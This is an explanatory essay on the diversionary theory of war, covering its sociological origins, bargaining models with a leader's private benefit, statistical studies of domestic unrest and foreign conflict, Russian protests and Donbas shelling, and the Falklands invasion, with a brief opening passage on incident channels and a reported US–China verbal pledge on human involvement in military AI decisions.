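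The incident channel could be the most useful of these measures. Iraq's quick explanation helped to contain the crisis after the attack on the *Stark*, and a government whose autonomous ship had fired by mistake would need to explain itself just as quickly. The channel would work only if someone answered and the other side believed them. Horowitz goes further and proposes an agreement on autonomous systems modelled on the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which set rules for ships and aircraft operating close to each other.

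Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI. He said this meant that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

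This agreement would cover much more than nuclear weapons, but it seems to be only verbal. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) records Xi as saying that AI must always remain under human control, but does not mention military decisions. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how it would work.

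A president could also satisfy Bessent's wording by approving the start of a campaign, even if software then chose thousands of targets and officers had seconds to check each one. The promise would not give leaders more time or better advice. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could put the promise in writing and say which decisions it covers.

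## Why would a leader in trouble at home start a conflict abroad?

The diversion claim, unlike most arguments about military competition, depends on leaders gaining personally from wars that harm their countries. In Shakespeare's *Henry IV*, the dying king, who had seized the throne, advises his son to keep restless subjects busy with "foreign quarrels". Attempts to explain why this might work came much later.

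### From a theory of groups to a theory of war

The German sociologist Georg Simmel gave the first systematic explanation early in the twentieth century. He argued that conflict with outsiders makes a group more united and more willing to accept central control. He therefore thought that war was sometimes "the last chance for a state ridden with inner antagonisms" to overcome them, but that the state might break up instead.

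In 1956 the American sociologist Lewis Coser argued that a foreign conflict unites a group only if the group already has some cohesion and its members generally believe that the threat concerns all of them. Otherwise the conflict worsens the group's divisions and can break it up. So a government can hope to gain from a foreign threat if its opponents still think of themselves as part of the same nation, but not if they would welcome an invader.

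Coser's condition complicates the diversion claim, because worse unrest gives a leader more need for a distraction but makes a foreign conflict less likely to unite the country. Moderate unrest should therefore tempt leaders more than extreme unrest. The historian Arno Mayer similarly argued that leaders hold back when tensions at home are severe enough or defeat is likely enough. Yet he also thought that domestic politics influenced decisions about war most in revolutionary times. These views are hard to reconcile, but both could be right if leaders misjudge how much danger they are in. Mayer believed that governments tended to exaggerate the threat of revolution and then overreact to it.

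By the 1980s political scientists had made many statistical comparisons of unrest and foreign conflict, and most had found no link, but historians kept describing wars that leaders seemed to have started for domestic reasons. The political scientist Jack Levy tried to explain the disagreement in *Domestic Politics and War* (1988) and, at greater length, in *The Diversionary Theory of War* (1989). He thought the main problem with the statistical studies was that they correlated measures of unrest and foreign conflict, mostly for the unusually peaceful years from 1955 to 1960, without a theory of how one might cause the other.

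A correlation between unrest and conflict can't show which came first. War can cause unrest, because governments raise taxes to pay for it and may have fewer soldiers to keep order. Unrest can also weaken a country so much that a neighbour attacks it. The historian Geoffrey Blainey thought this happened more often than diversion, though Levy considered the question unsettled. Most of the studies also ignored Coser's condition. If moderate unrest makes foreign conflict more likely and extreme unrest makes it less likely, a study that combines the two may find no relationship.

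Levy tentatively concluded that the link between trouble at home and conflict abroad was stronger than it appeared in the statistics. This may put too much trust in historians' accounts. Most governments have some trouble at home, so a historian who looks for a domestic motive behind a war will usually find one. But Levy was right that a useful test must start with a clear explanation of how the leader is supposed to gain from the conflict.

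### How a leader might gain

The simplest explanation is that the leader hopes for a **rally effect**, a short-lived rise in a leader's popularity at the start of an international crisis or war. This requires an enemy that people already dislike, and the conflict must begin shortly before an election or a vote of confidence, because the popularity fades.

A leader can also **blame an outsider** for the trouble, for example by accusing a neighbour of arming rebels or a trading partner of destroying jobs. People have to believe the accusation, which limits the choice of target. But the accusation may be enough without any fighting, so this tactic explains hostile speeches better than it explains invasions.

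Voters cannot observe how competent their leader is, so they judge by results. A leader with a poor economic record may therefore want a foreign success to show competence. Diana Richards and colleagues (1993) and Alastair Smith (1996) built mathematical models of this idea. In Smith's model, the temptation to fight is greatest when an election is close, because a leader who is certain to win or lose cannot change the result by fighting.

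**Gambling for resurrection** means taking a risky action abroad because the leader expects to be removed from office anyway and has little more to lose. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) treats it as a problem of how citizens control their leader. Citizens know much less than the leader about a foreign intervention, so they have to judge it largely by how it turns out. The threat of removal may discourage a leader from starting a reckless war, but it also gives a leader who is already losing one a reason to fight on.

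Suppose a leader has a 10% chance of keeping office in peacetime, the country has a 30% chance of winning a war, and victory would save the leader's career. War triples the leader's chance of keeping office, although the country will probably lose. This is compatible with Smith's model, which gives leaders no reason to fight if they are certain to lose office even after a victory. The leader in this example still hopes that a big enough success would save their career.

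Finally, a foreign threat can **justify repression**. A government at war can ban protests, censor newspapers and jail its critics as traitors. Levy cites the historian Georges Michon, who thought that some French politicians wanted war in 1792 partly because it would give the government dictatorial powers. Liporace mentions an account in which politicians used the Yugoslav wars of the 1990s to demobilise opposition at home, and suggests that being at war can help a leader even without patriotic feeling or victory.

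These accounts lead to different expectations about when a leader will act and against whom.

| How the leader gains | When the temptation is greatest | Likeliest target |
|---|---|---|
| Rally | Support is falling and a vote is near | A familiar enemy |
| Blaming an outsider | People disagree about what caused the trouble | A country they could believe was responsible |
| Showing competence | The leader's survival is in doubt but not hopeless | An opponent that is impressive to beat but beatable |
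| Gambling for resurrection | The leader expects to lose office | A strong opponent, or any target with a big enough prize |
| Justifying repression | Opposition is growing but the police and army are loyal | An enemy that looks threatening for a long time |

Haynes (2017) pointed out in *Diversionary Conflict* that despite a huge literature, nobody had tested the rally and gambling theories against each other, although they predict different kinds of target. The variety of theories also weakens the diversion claim. If a troubled leader might attack a weak country or a strong one, before an election or after losing all hope of staying in power, almost any war can look diversionary afterwards. Evidence for a particular mechanism therefore supports the claim better than evidence that a leader who went to war had problems at home.

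### What a private benefit does to bargaining

Whatever the mechanism, it enters the bargaining model as a private benefit of war, b, which is what a leader personally gains from fighting, measured on the same scale as the territory in dispute. A's leader now expects p − cA + b from war and will refuse any settlement that gives A less. B will still concede up to p + cB. The bargaining range therefore shrinks by b and disappears only when b exceeds cA + cB, the two countries' combined costs of fighting.

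With a 0.6 chance of victory for A and costs of 0.15 each:

- If b is 0, any share for A between 0.45 and 0.75 prevents war.
- If b is 0.10, the range is 0.55 to 0.75.
- If b is 0.20, it is 0.65 to 0.75.
- If b is more than 0.30, no settlement is acceptable to both sides.

The bargaining model can still apply when a leader bears few of the losses from war or gains personally from fighting, although *Unchecked Interests*, a teaching text on the model, claims otherwise. Even a leader who cares nothing about A's losses and gains 0.10 from war would accept a share of 0.70, and B would rather concede that share than fight because it would suffer losses of its own in a war.

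So a leader in trouble at home demands more well before the trouble makes war unavoidable, as Ahmer Tarar showed with a fuller model in 2006. If B knows about the trouble, it will probably concede more. A troubled leader may therefore get better terms than a popular one without a war.

The danger is greater when A doesn't know how much B would concede. In the earlier example of a single demand, a private benefit of 0.10 raises the chance of war from 25% to 42%, the same effect as machines that cut A's cost of fighting from 0.15 to 0.05. A private benefit of 0.20 raises it to 58%. *Scapegoating Strategically* (Gent 2009) also models two states that are uncertain about each other, and finds that diversionary incentives in the attacking state lead to more wars.

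Only the extra gain from fighting counts towards b. If forcing B to back down would make A's leader just as popular as defeating B, the leader has no private reason to prefer war. This matters most for the competence mechanism, since a diplomatic victory can also make a leader look competent. A leader who wants emergency powers may need a lasting confrontation, though not necessarily fighting.

The private benefit, b, can also be negative, for example when fighting would make A's leader more likely to lose office. Including leaders in the model can then widen the bargaining range, which Game Theory 101's *Bargaining and Leaders* calls "peace through instability." If b is −0.10, the range grows to 0.35–0.75. Insecurity at home could therefore make a leader more cautious, and we can't tell from the theory alone which effect is more common.

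A small diversionary clash does little harm to either country, so the leader's private benefit, b, has less to outweigh. But b is also smaller. *The “Rally-'Round-the-Flag” Phenomenon and the Diversionary Use of Force* (Murray, 2017) reviewed the research on rallies and concluded that only wars and other spectacular events reliably produce large ones. Wars are also the hardest conflicts to control, so a leader who needs a large private benefit usually has to accept great harm and risk to get it.

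A leader's private benefit from war might matter most when the country also has another reason to fight. Levy suggested that leaders who face both divisions at home and military decline may be especially willing to gamble on a war, and noted that some historians explain Germany's behaviour in 1914 this way. The two-period example of preventive war supports this. If A has a 0.7 chance of winning a war with small losses today and expects no decline, war is worth 1.3 and the best peace 1.7, so the private benefit b must exceed 0.4 for the leader to prefer war. If A expects its chance to fall to 0.5, the best peace is worth only 1.5, and b must exceed only 0.2. This decline would not cause a war by itself, because peace is still worth more than war, but it halves the private benefit needed for one.

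### Reasons for doubt

**Strategic avoidance** is the tendency of other governments to keep out of disputes with a leader who has visible domestic reasons to fight. A rival might postpone a border patrol until after the leader's election, or settle a fishing quarrel before the leader can use it as a pretext. Smith pointed out that this could make diversion rare even if leaders badly wanted it, because they would run out of provocations to respond to. It would also make the motive hard to detect in statistics on disputes.

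Avoidance only works if the troubled leader needs a provocation, and some leaders can invade without one. But Murray points out that a leader who starts a conflict without a plausible reason risks looking politically motivated, which could make the trouble at home worse. Avoidance therefore most affects leaders who have to explain themselves to a sceptical public.

Rivals may instead take advantage of the trouble, as Blainey expected. Arena and Bak (2015), in *Diversionary Incentives, Rally Effects, and Crisis Bargaining*, used a formal model to argue that leaders with diversionary incentives should, if anything, be more likely to become targets of disputes, though only under restrictive conditions. Their monthly data on the United States and its rivals from 1956 to 1996 gave this tentative support and gave none to strategic avoidance. They doubted that diversionary incentives help much in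 understanding conflict. Testing this only on the United States is odd, however, since few rivals would think unrest had left a superpower too weak to fight back.

Murray describes the political scientist Michael Colaresi's argument that voters are less likely to rally behind a president who is unpopular, caught in a scandal or close to an election, because they have reason to doubt the president's motives. If so, leaders are least likely to get a rally when they most need one. This is a serious problem for the rally mechanism but a smaller one for gambling, since a spectacular victory may impress even voters who distrust the leader's reasons for fighting.

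Unrest also keeps the army busy at home. Soldiers guarding ministries and breaking up strikes can't invade a neighbour, and conscripts from a region hostile to the government may refuse to go. Sending troops abroad anyway is dangerous because, as Levy notes, war can weaken a government's ability to repress its opponents and encourage them to rebel. A ruler who fears a coup more than a riot might still want ambitious officers occupied at the border. Plots within the elite could therefore make a ruler more likely to start a conflict, even while mass unrest makes the same ruler less likely to.

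### Elected leaders and dictators

Democratic leaders may have more reason than other leaders to use a conflict as a diversion, but they also face more obstacles. They depend on public support and face elections on known dates, so a rally or a show of competence helps them more. But democracies' openness makes their leaders' troubles visible to rivals and lets opposition parties and journalists question their motives. A legislature may also refuse to pay for a war. Democratic leaders have fewer likely targets too, since democracies have almost never fought wars against each other.

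Dictators need popularity less than elected leaders do and can hide bad news from the public for longer, but they can't easily retire. An elected leader who loses office usually goes home, while a dictator overthrown in a coup may face prison, exile or death. In *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans argued that leaders who fear violent removal have the most reason to fight.

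The gambling example can include this difference. The leader still has a 10% chance of keeping office in peace and a 30% chance in war. In this version, staying in office counts as 1, a safe retirement as 0, and prison, exile or death as −1.

| If the leader loses office | Value of peace | Value of war |
|---|---|---|
| Safe retirement, even after defeat | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Safe retirement in peace, punishment after defeat | 0.1 | −0.4 |
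| Punishment either way | −0.8 | −0.4 |

A leader who expects punishment either way gains 0.4 by fighting, twice as much as one who can always retire safely. A leader who can retire safely now but would be punished after a defeat has a strong reason to keep the peace. Elected leaders probably fall between the first two rows, because a lost war can bring disgrace or prosecution. In this example, an elected leader also prefers peace if defeat is at least about 0.3 worse than an ordinary retirement.

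Chiozza and Goemans's argument explains why two equally insecure leaders might behave very differently, which a theory based only on the chance of losing office can't do. But it depends on war improving the dictator's odds of avoiding a violent end. If the army is already close to mutiny, a war may bring that end sooner. There may also be no single leader making the decision. Levy points out that a faction may seek a foreign confrontation to weaken its rivals in the same government, even under a secure ruler.

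In principle, a country could avoid such a war by promising its ruler a safe retirement, which would do it much less harm than fighting. But the ruler has to believe the promise will last, and nobody can guarantee that a later government will keep it. Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia, resigned in 2003 and accepted asylum in Nigeria. Three years later Nigeria agreed to give him up, and an international court eventually sentenced him to 50 years in prison for aiding war crimes in Sierra Leone. The sentence was just, but his case gave other rulers a reason to distrust offers of asylum.

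## Do governments facing unrest start more conflicts?

Trouble at home could make a leader more willing to start a conflict abroad, or more afraid to, and theory alone isn't enough to tell which effect is stronger. Since the 1960s, political scientists have tried to find out by counting cases of domestic trouble and foreign conflict. They still disagree, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they count.

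### The first counts

Rudolph Rummel published the first well-known count in 1963. For 77 countries in 1955–57, he collected nine measures of conflict at home, such as riots, strikes and purges, and thirteen of conflict abroad, from diplomatic protests to wars. If unrest led governments to start conflicts, countries with more conflict at home should also have had more abroad, but on the whole they didn't. Raymond Tanter repeated the study in 1966 with 83 countries and data for 1958–60. He found at most a weak link, slightly stronger when he compared unrest with foreign conflict in later years.

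Jonathan Wilkenfeld suspected that analyzing all countries together hid a link that existed only in some. When he sorted them by type of government, he found that particular kinds of unrest went with particular kinds of foreign conflict. Sorting them was reasonable, but it multiplied the number of comparisons, and with enough comparisons a few links will appear by chance. Zhang (2024) reports in *Domestic Turmoil and Diversionary Hypothesis*, a review of this research, that Hazlewood's 1975 study of 75 countries from 1954 to 1966 got different results for different years.

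Levy pointed out that most of these studies covered unusually peaceful years. Their results are evidence against a strong general link between unrest and everyday hostility, but they include too few wars to settle whether unrest causes war.

### American presidents

Many researchers then turned to the United States, which has good data on its economy and its presidents' popularity and is strong enough to use force almost anywhere. Charles Ostrom and Brian Job (1986) examined whether the president used major military force short of war in each quarter from 1949 to 1976. Conditions at home predicted the use of force better than conditions abroad did. Clifton Morgan and Kenneth Bickers (1992) argued that presidents worry most about losing their own supporters, since the other party's voters would not support them anyway. They found that between 1953 and 1976 the United States started more disputes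 when the president's support within his own party was low.

Using American data for 1953 to 1988, Gregory Hess and Athanasios Orphanides (1995) put the chance that the United States would start or escalate a conflict at over 60% in years when the economy was weak and the president was up for re-election. In other years it was about 30%.

Doubling the risk is a large effect, but 36 years is a small sample. Suppose ten of those years had been of the dangerous kind, with conflict in six of them and in eight of the other 26. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in nine. The idea of a pre-election war also fits poorly with Kurt Gaubatz's (1991) finding that democracies were more likely to use force soon after an election than just before one, perhaps because their leaders saw war as a danger to their re-election.

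Benjamin Fordham (1998) found that Republican presidents used force more when unemployment was high, and Democratic ones when inflation was high. He reasoned that each party's supporters would dislike the usual remedy for that problem, which made a foreign distraction more attractive. Joanne Gowa (1998) studied American disputes from 1870 to 1992 and found that neither elections nor the party in power made any difference.

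The studies partly counted different things. Gowa used the standard data on militarized disputes. Fordham and Christopher Sarver later objected that these data include incidents no president ordered, such as the seizure of fishing boats, and omit many deployments that presidents ordered.

The strongest challenge to the diversion claim came from James Meernik and Richard Waterman (1996). They listed occasions between 1953 and 1988 when a president could plausibly have used force, and checked whether presidents in trouble at home were more likely to use it. According to Zhang, they concluded that the link between domestic politics and the use of force is almost non-existent.

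The American evidence is therefore divided, and it mostly concerns small actions. Sending an aircraft carrier to a foreign coast counts as a use of force in several of these studies. Even if presidents do that more often when there is trouble at home, very few such orders come close to starting a war.

### Other countries

Brett Ashley Leeds and David Davis (1997) studied 18 rich democracies from 1952 to 1988. Leaders with a weak economy or an approaching election did not start noticeably more disputes, but other countries behaved less aggressively towards them. This fits strategic avoidance, although Arena and Bak's later data on the United States gave tentative evidence of the opposite.

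Chiozza and Goemans (2003) estimated the risk of losing office for leaders around the world from 1919 onwards and found that leaders at greater risk started fewer international crises. Crises also made leaders more likely to lose office, which would be a good reason for caution.

This result is hard to reconcile with the simple version of the diversion claim. It fits better with Chiozza and Goemans's later argument that leaders who fear prison, exile or death have the most reason to fight. A single measure of the risk of losing office doesn't distinguish a lost election from a violent coup. Prime ministers who expect to retire safely could easily outnumber dictators who expect to be killed, which would hide any tendency of those dictators to start conflicts.

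The evidence on economic trouble supports the claim somewhat more. John Oneal and Jaroslav Tir (2006) studied the years from 1921 to 2001 and found that slow growth made democracies, but not autocracies, more likely to start disputes in which people died. The effect was so small that only an exceptionally deep slump would have cancelled out the usual peace between two democracies.

Jung (2024), in *Economic slowdowns and international conflict*, looked at whether growth was slowing rather than how low it was. In data on pairs of states from 1950 to 2010, a state was more likely to start a military conflict when its growth was slowing. Public expectations might explain this, since people used to 8% growth may be angrier about 4% than people who have never had more than 2%.

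In *The Dividends of Diversion*, Kisangani and Pickering (2009) studied military interventions by 140 countries from 1950 to 1996, using a statistical method that tries to separate the effect of trouble at home on intervention from the reverse effect. They found that mature democracies were more prone than non-democracies to intervene to divert attention from trouble at home, and gained more from doing so. Other research is divided on whether democracies do this more. Of the nine studies they list on the question, four found that democracies used diversionary force more than autocracies, four found the opposite, and one found no difference.

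Some researchers have had more success by looking at what countries were quarrelling about. In *Territorial Diversion* (2010), Tir argued that people care so much about land that an unpopular leader gains most from a territorial quarrel. He found the diversionary pattern in territorial conflicts but not in others. In *Contentious Issues as Opportunities for Diversionary Behavior* (2010), Mitchell and Thyne looked at states with competing claims to territory, sea areas or rivers, and found that those with high inflation were more likely to start a militarized dispute.

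### Is moderate unrest the most dangerous?

Coser's argument implies that governments facing unrest should start more conflicts. Zhang tested the idea on pairs of states that had an open quarrel over territory, sea or rivers between 1962 and 2001, mainly in the Americas and western Europe. Each state counted as a possible attacker in each year of each quarrel, which gave 5,766 observations. In about 6% of them, the state started a militarized dispute over the issue. Zhang measured unrest by counting events in the previous year, including demonstrations, general strikes, riots, purges, government crises, guerrilla attacks, assassinations and revolutions.

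Zhang found no detectable effect of unrest when he assumed that the chance of starting a dispute rises steadily with it. He then allowed for a curve, and found that the chance rose by about half as unrest went from 0 to 30 events, peaked at around 40, and then fell. For example, a state with a 6% chance of starting a dispute in a year without unrest would have a 9% chance in a year with 30 events. If one dispute in twelve became a war, the state's yearly risk of war would rise from 0.5% to 0.75%.

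The evidence for the curve is weak. Zhang used a one-tailed test, which counts only chance results in the direction the theory predicts. Most researchers count chance results in both directions, and by that standard a coefficient as large as Zhang's would turn up about one time in ten even if unrest had no effect. Zhang also reports that the chance of a dispute fell by 80% between 30 and 80 events, but the published coefficients imply a fall of at most about half.

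Zhang also separated the kinds of unrest. Purges and government crises, which he calls elite unrest, were associated with more disputes. He found no such association for demonstrations, strikes and riots, or for guerrilla war, assassinations and revolutions. According to Zhang, going from no elite events to seven raised the chance of a dispute by 40%, but the published coefficient implies that the chance would more than double. The statistical evidence for the elite unrest result is no stronger than for the curve.

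Zhang treats elite unrest as moderate and mass unrest as mild, which is debatable, since a week of riots can threaten a government more than a cabinet quarrel does. The distinction still matters for the diversion claim, because people who lose their jobs are much more likely to march or strike than to organise a purge, and Zhang found no sign that marches and strikes lead to disputes. Mass unrest might still lead to disputes indirectly, by setting off a crisis inside the government.

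### Hostile words

A government facing unrest may insult other countries without threatening them. *Diverting domestic turmoil* (Amarasinghe, 2021) uses news reports to follow 190 countries month by month from 1997 to 2014. It measures unrest by combining reported events with a scale from conflict to cooperation. Governments facing more unrest made more hostile statements about other countries, typically weak ones. The journal version (2022) describes this as an easy, low-risk tactic but reports no evidence that it reduced the unrest.

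News reports may exaggerate the pattern. Journalists pay more attention to a country in turmoil, so they may report more of its government's angry statements even if the government makes no more than usual.

*Prosperity and posturing* (2025), a later study from the University of Sydney, found that governments also become more hostile when their people are happier. Amarasinghe and Baragwanath looked at 18,330 pairs of countries from 2001 to 2019. To get closer to an experiment, they used swings in world commodity prices, which can enrich an oil or copper exporter for reasons that have little to do with its own politics. They found that these windfalls reduced public discontent and made governments more aggressive, mainly in words. Military aggression did not increase, and the targets were minor countries whose trade and investment the government could do without.

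Both results could be right. A government might insult a neighbour to distract people in a bad year and to show off in a good one. If so, hostile statements are poor evidence that a government is trying to distract its people, since confident governments make them too. Neither study gives much reason to expect unrest to lead to fighting.

### Protests in Russia and shelling in Ukraine

Governments rarely start wars, which makes it hard to test why they do. *Diversionary Escalation* (Ayers, Blair and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by studying a conflict that was already under way. From 2014, Russian-backed separatists fought Ukrainian forces in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine. In the seven years before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, the fighting intensified repeatedly while the front line barely moved. By then the conflict had killed more than 14,000 people.

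In their theory, people are more likely to join a protest if they think the government is weak and that others will join too. State media can use fighting abroad to make both harder to judge. A proxy war, in which a government backs local fighters instead of openly sending its own army, suits this purpose because it costs less than a new war and the government can deny responsibility. In the model, proxy wars appeal to governments on the verge of falling, and also to governments that would survive anyway but face serious opposition.

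The researchers took their data on the fighting from the daily reports of ceasefire monitors sent by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), who watched the front with patrols, sensors and aircraft. The resulting data set gives the location, target and tactic of 1.87 million ceasefire violations between April 2015 and February 2022, according to the Becker Friedman Institute, an economics institute at the University of Chicago. The researchers matched these with detailed records of anti-government protests in Russia. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the researchers work, reports that separatist violence in Ukraine increased after periods of heightened protest.

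Neither the paper's abstract nor the two Chicago accounts gives the size of the increase. The data set averages about 750 violations a day. Soldiers at the front would hardly have noticed an extra 15 a day, a rise of 2%, but an extra 750 would have been a serious escalation.

Even with so many incidents, the number of separate waves of protest limits how much the study can prove. Russia had many small protests in these years but only a few large waves, such as the one that followed the arrest of opposition leader Alexei Navalny in January 2021. If those waves happened to coincide with something else that increased the fighting, the shelling would seem to follow the protests even if the Kremlin was not responding to them.

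That wave shows how hard it is to separate the explanations. Euromaidan Press (2021) reported that the number of Ukrainian soldiers killed or wounded at the front rose from 6 in October 2020 to 12 in January 2021 and 30 in February. Diversion could explain the rise, but a Ukrainian analyst quoted in the article thought Moscow was pressing President Volodymyr Zelenskyy to make concessions in negotiations. Russia massed troops near the border that spring. ACLED's *Ceasefire Violations and Key Developments in Donbas*, based on the group's records of political violence, describes spikes in violations during such build-ups.

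Analysts have offered local explanations for other rises in violence. RUSI's *Rising Tensions in Ukraine* argued that each side was probably trying to provoke the other into breaking the ceasefire. An article in Good Authority, a political science publication, suggested that Putin was using small campaigns to test the separatists Russia supported. Neither explains why violence would regularly follow protests in Russian cities, so the link that Ayers and colleagues found is some evidence for diversion. The season could explain part of the link, because fighting in the Donbas usually picked up in warmer months, when people may also be more willing to protest.

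The monitors also couldn't always tell who had fired, and they described most violations as "undetermined", according to the Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group. Some of the extra violence after protests may therefore have been Ukrainian fire, although Ukrainians shooting back at separatists would still be part of an escalation the separatists began.

Ayers and colleagues analysed the text of Russian television, radio and print coverage and found that it became more hostile to Ukraine when opposition protests increased, which makes deliberate diversion more plausible. This wouldn't prove much on its own, because heavier fighting for any reason would also make coverage more hostile. The best evidence would be coverage that became more hostile after protests even when there was little fighting.

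This study is probably the strongest statistical evidence that an authoritarian government has used violence abroad as a diversion. The Russian government was also arresting protesters at the time, so it did not have to choose between diversion and repression. The study does not show that protests caused the full-scale invasion of February 2022. By then the government had imprisoned Navalny and broken up his organisation, and it faced much less open opposition than it had a year earlier.

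### Why the results conflict

Researchers have used riots, purges, inflation, slow growth, low approval ratings and the risk of losing office as measures of trouble at home. A leader can have some of these problems without the others. A president may be unpopular because of inflation but have three safe years left in office, and a general who faces no protests may be a week away from a coup. Jung found that slowing growth and political unrest had different effects, so a single measure that combines them could easily hide both.

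Governments also differ in their **opportunity** to start conflicts. A government with no existing dispute will struggle to start a convincing one. Sara Mitchell and Brandon Prins (2004) found that turmoil made states more likely to use force if they had an established rival and less likely if they did not. If they are right, a study that averages over all states, as many early studies did, could find no overall effect because the two effects offset each other.

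Researchers who account for opportunity still disagree about which states troubled leaders target. Haynes compared the rally and gambling theories and found that leaders facing unrest tended to avoid traditional enemies and challenge more powerful states, according to Peace Science Digest's *The House Is On Fire, Should We Go To War?*

| Study | Sign of trouble | What the government did | Likeliest target |
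|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and Thyne | High inflation | Started a militarized dispute | A state contesting an important issue over which force had already been used |
| Haynes | Riots, strikes and demonstrations | Started a militarized dispute | A more powerful state |
| Jung | Slowing growth | Started a military conflict | A dependent trade partner, when an autocracy attacked a democracy |
| Amarasinghe | Unrest in news reports | Made hostile statements | A weak or closely linked country |

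Some of these differences make sense, since insulting a weak neighbour is safe, while a leader who wants to look competent may need a more impressive opponent. But with so many signs of trouble and kinds of target to test, some combination is bound to look significant by chance, and journals prefer to publish significant results. No single row deserves much confidence until other researchers have found the same pattern in new data.

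**Strategic avoidance**, in which rivals provoke a leader less often during unrest at home, could hide the leader's motive to fight. Suppose rivals normally provoke a leader ten times a year, and the leader escalates one provocation in ten. During unrest, the leader escalates one in five, but rivals provoke only five times a year. Both cases produce one conflict a year, so a study that counts conflicts would find no effect of unrest, even though the leader has become twice as willing to fight.

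If rivals avoid provoking leaders who are in trouble at home, those leaders have fewer opportunities to use force. Counting how leaders respond to each opportunity should still show whether trouble at home makes them more likely to use force. Meernik and Waterman did roughly this and found almost no effect. Avoidance is therefore a poor explanation for their result, unless rivals avoid exactly the provocations that a troubled leader would most want to answer.

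**Reverse causation** could make diversion look more common than it is. A government preparing for war may call up reservists or print money, which can cause unrest before the war starts. Comparing this year's conflicts with last year's unrest, as Zhang does, doesn't remove the problem, because governments often prepare for war for longer than a year. Commodity prices allow a better test, since a single country's war plans seldom move them much. But a rise in the price of a country's exports also gives its government money to spend on the army, so the government's behaviour may change for reasons other than the public's mood.

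Whether researchers study starting a conflict or escalating one also matters. Letting commanders on an existing front fire more often is a much smaller gamble than starting a war to distract from protests, and a government can reverse it within days. Most cross-national studies count new disputes, so they would miss a government that escalated this way for years within the same conflict. Ayers and colleagues could therefore be right about Russia even though most of the evidence for a general link between unrest and new conflicts is weak. Diversion would then be a greater danger where hostile forces already face each other, such as along the line dividing Indian and Pakistani troops in Kashmir. A government there can order heavier shelling without intending a war, but it can't be sure how the other side will respond.

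## Were the best-known diversionary wars diversionary?

A war is diversionary only if the leaders who started it faced trouble at home before they decided to fight, spoke or acted as if that trouble mattered, and would not have fought for foreign-policy reasons alone. People often call a war diversionary just because a government in trouble at home started it.

Unwillingness is the hardest of these to check, because it depends on what the same leaders would have done in calmer times. The best evidence is usually how their government behaved in the same dispute, or a similar one, when it was more secure. The requirement is also strict, because trouble at home can be one of several causes of a war. A war that leaders might have fought anyway may still be partly diversionary, but it is much weaker evidence that unrest causes wars.

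### The Falklands

Writers on diversionary war cite the Falklands War more than any other case, and Levy treated it as a typical example. Britain expelled Argentine settlers from the Falkland Islands in 1833, and Argentina, which calls them the Malvinas, has wanted the islands back ever since. Its military government seized them on 2 April 1982. Britain sent a fleet and had retaken them by 14 June. The war killed about 900 people.

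The junta, made up of the heads of the army, navy and air force, had ruled since a coup in March 1976, and it certainly had problems. *The Origins of the South Atlantic War* (Arquilla and Moyano Rasmussen, 2001) reports that the regime is known to have kidnapped and tortured at least 7,840 people, and that the true number may be as high as 30,000. When the invasion began, *Time* put inflation at about 130% and unemployment at 13%. On 30 March security forces violently broke up a labour demonstration in Buenos Aires. Three days later troops landed in the Falklands, and a union leader whom the junta had just jailed over the demonstration offered to lead a delegation to the islands.

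Oakes (2006), in *Diversionary War and Argentina's Invasion of the Falkland Islands*, argued that Argentina's junta chose war largely because it could neither afford reforms nor suppress the unrest. Levy and Vakili (1992) put more weight on divisions within the armed forces, which a popular war might ease. Upp (2011), in *Risky Invasions*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, used prospect theory, which holds that people take bigger risks to avoid losses than to make gains. Upp argued that the junta risked invasion in 1982 because it was about to lose power.

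The demonstration of 30 March can't have caused the invasion, because the fleet had already sailed on 28 March. Planning had begun by December 1981, when the head of the navy, Admiral Jorge Anaya, asked Vice-Admiral Juan José Lombardo for an invasion plan. In the first week of January the junta decided to use force if the February talks with Britain failed. It first considered invading in July, and later in mid-May.

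The talks got nowhere. In March some Argentine scrap-metal merchants raised their country's flag on South Georgia, a British-held island far to the east of the Falklands. The junta suspected that Britain was sending ships in response, which would have made an invasion much harder, so it brought the invasion forward to 2 April. Otherwise it had good reasons to wait, because Britain had announced large cuts to its forces for later in 1982 and the southern winter would have made it very difficult for Britain to send a fleet.

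It is less clear when the junta firmly decided to invade. Naval commanders later testified that it decided in late December. But *The Year of the Malvinas* quotes one of those commanders, Rear-Admiral Gualter Allara, as saying that "it was only a contingency plan" and that the lack of progress in negotiations set the mood. If Allara was right, the junta did not firmly decide until the last week of March, when public anger was growing.

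If the decision was made in December, it came before the famous demonstration but well after trouble had begun in Argentina. Unions had called a general strike in July 1981, and the main political parties had joined forces that month to press for a return to civilian rule.

### What the junta said under oath

After the war, an official commission under General Benjamín Rattenbach questioned the junta and many other officials under oath, and asked them directly whether the invasion had been a diversion. Argentina declassified the records in 2012, and Schenoni, Braniff and Battaglino (2019), in *Was the Malvinas/Falklands a Diversionary War?*, found little sign in them that domestic politics mattered. In January 1982 no more than ten people, all officers, knew about the plan. The interior minister heard about the invasion a few hours before it happened, and the economy minister heard afterwards.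 Nobody had prepared a propaganda campaign, which is odd if the aim was to win over the public.

This evidence is good but not conclusive. The officers had just lost a war and could expect punishment for it, and admitting they had started it to save themselves would have made things worse. They also had to keep the plan secret to surprise Britain, and the junta hardly needed a campaign to make the invasion popular, since Argentine schools taught children that the islands belonged to Argentina.

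Argentina's actions when the junta was more secure are stronger evidence. After the 1976 coup, Argentina set up a base on Thule, another remote island that Britain claimed. On 22 December 1978 it launched an operation to seize disputed islands from Chile, in a year when the economy was recovering and Argentina had won the football World Cup. According to Schenoni and colleagues, a storm stopped the fleet twenty nautical miles off the Chilean coast, and the Pope's offer to mediate then averted a war.

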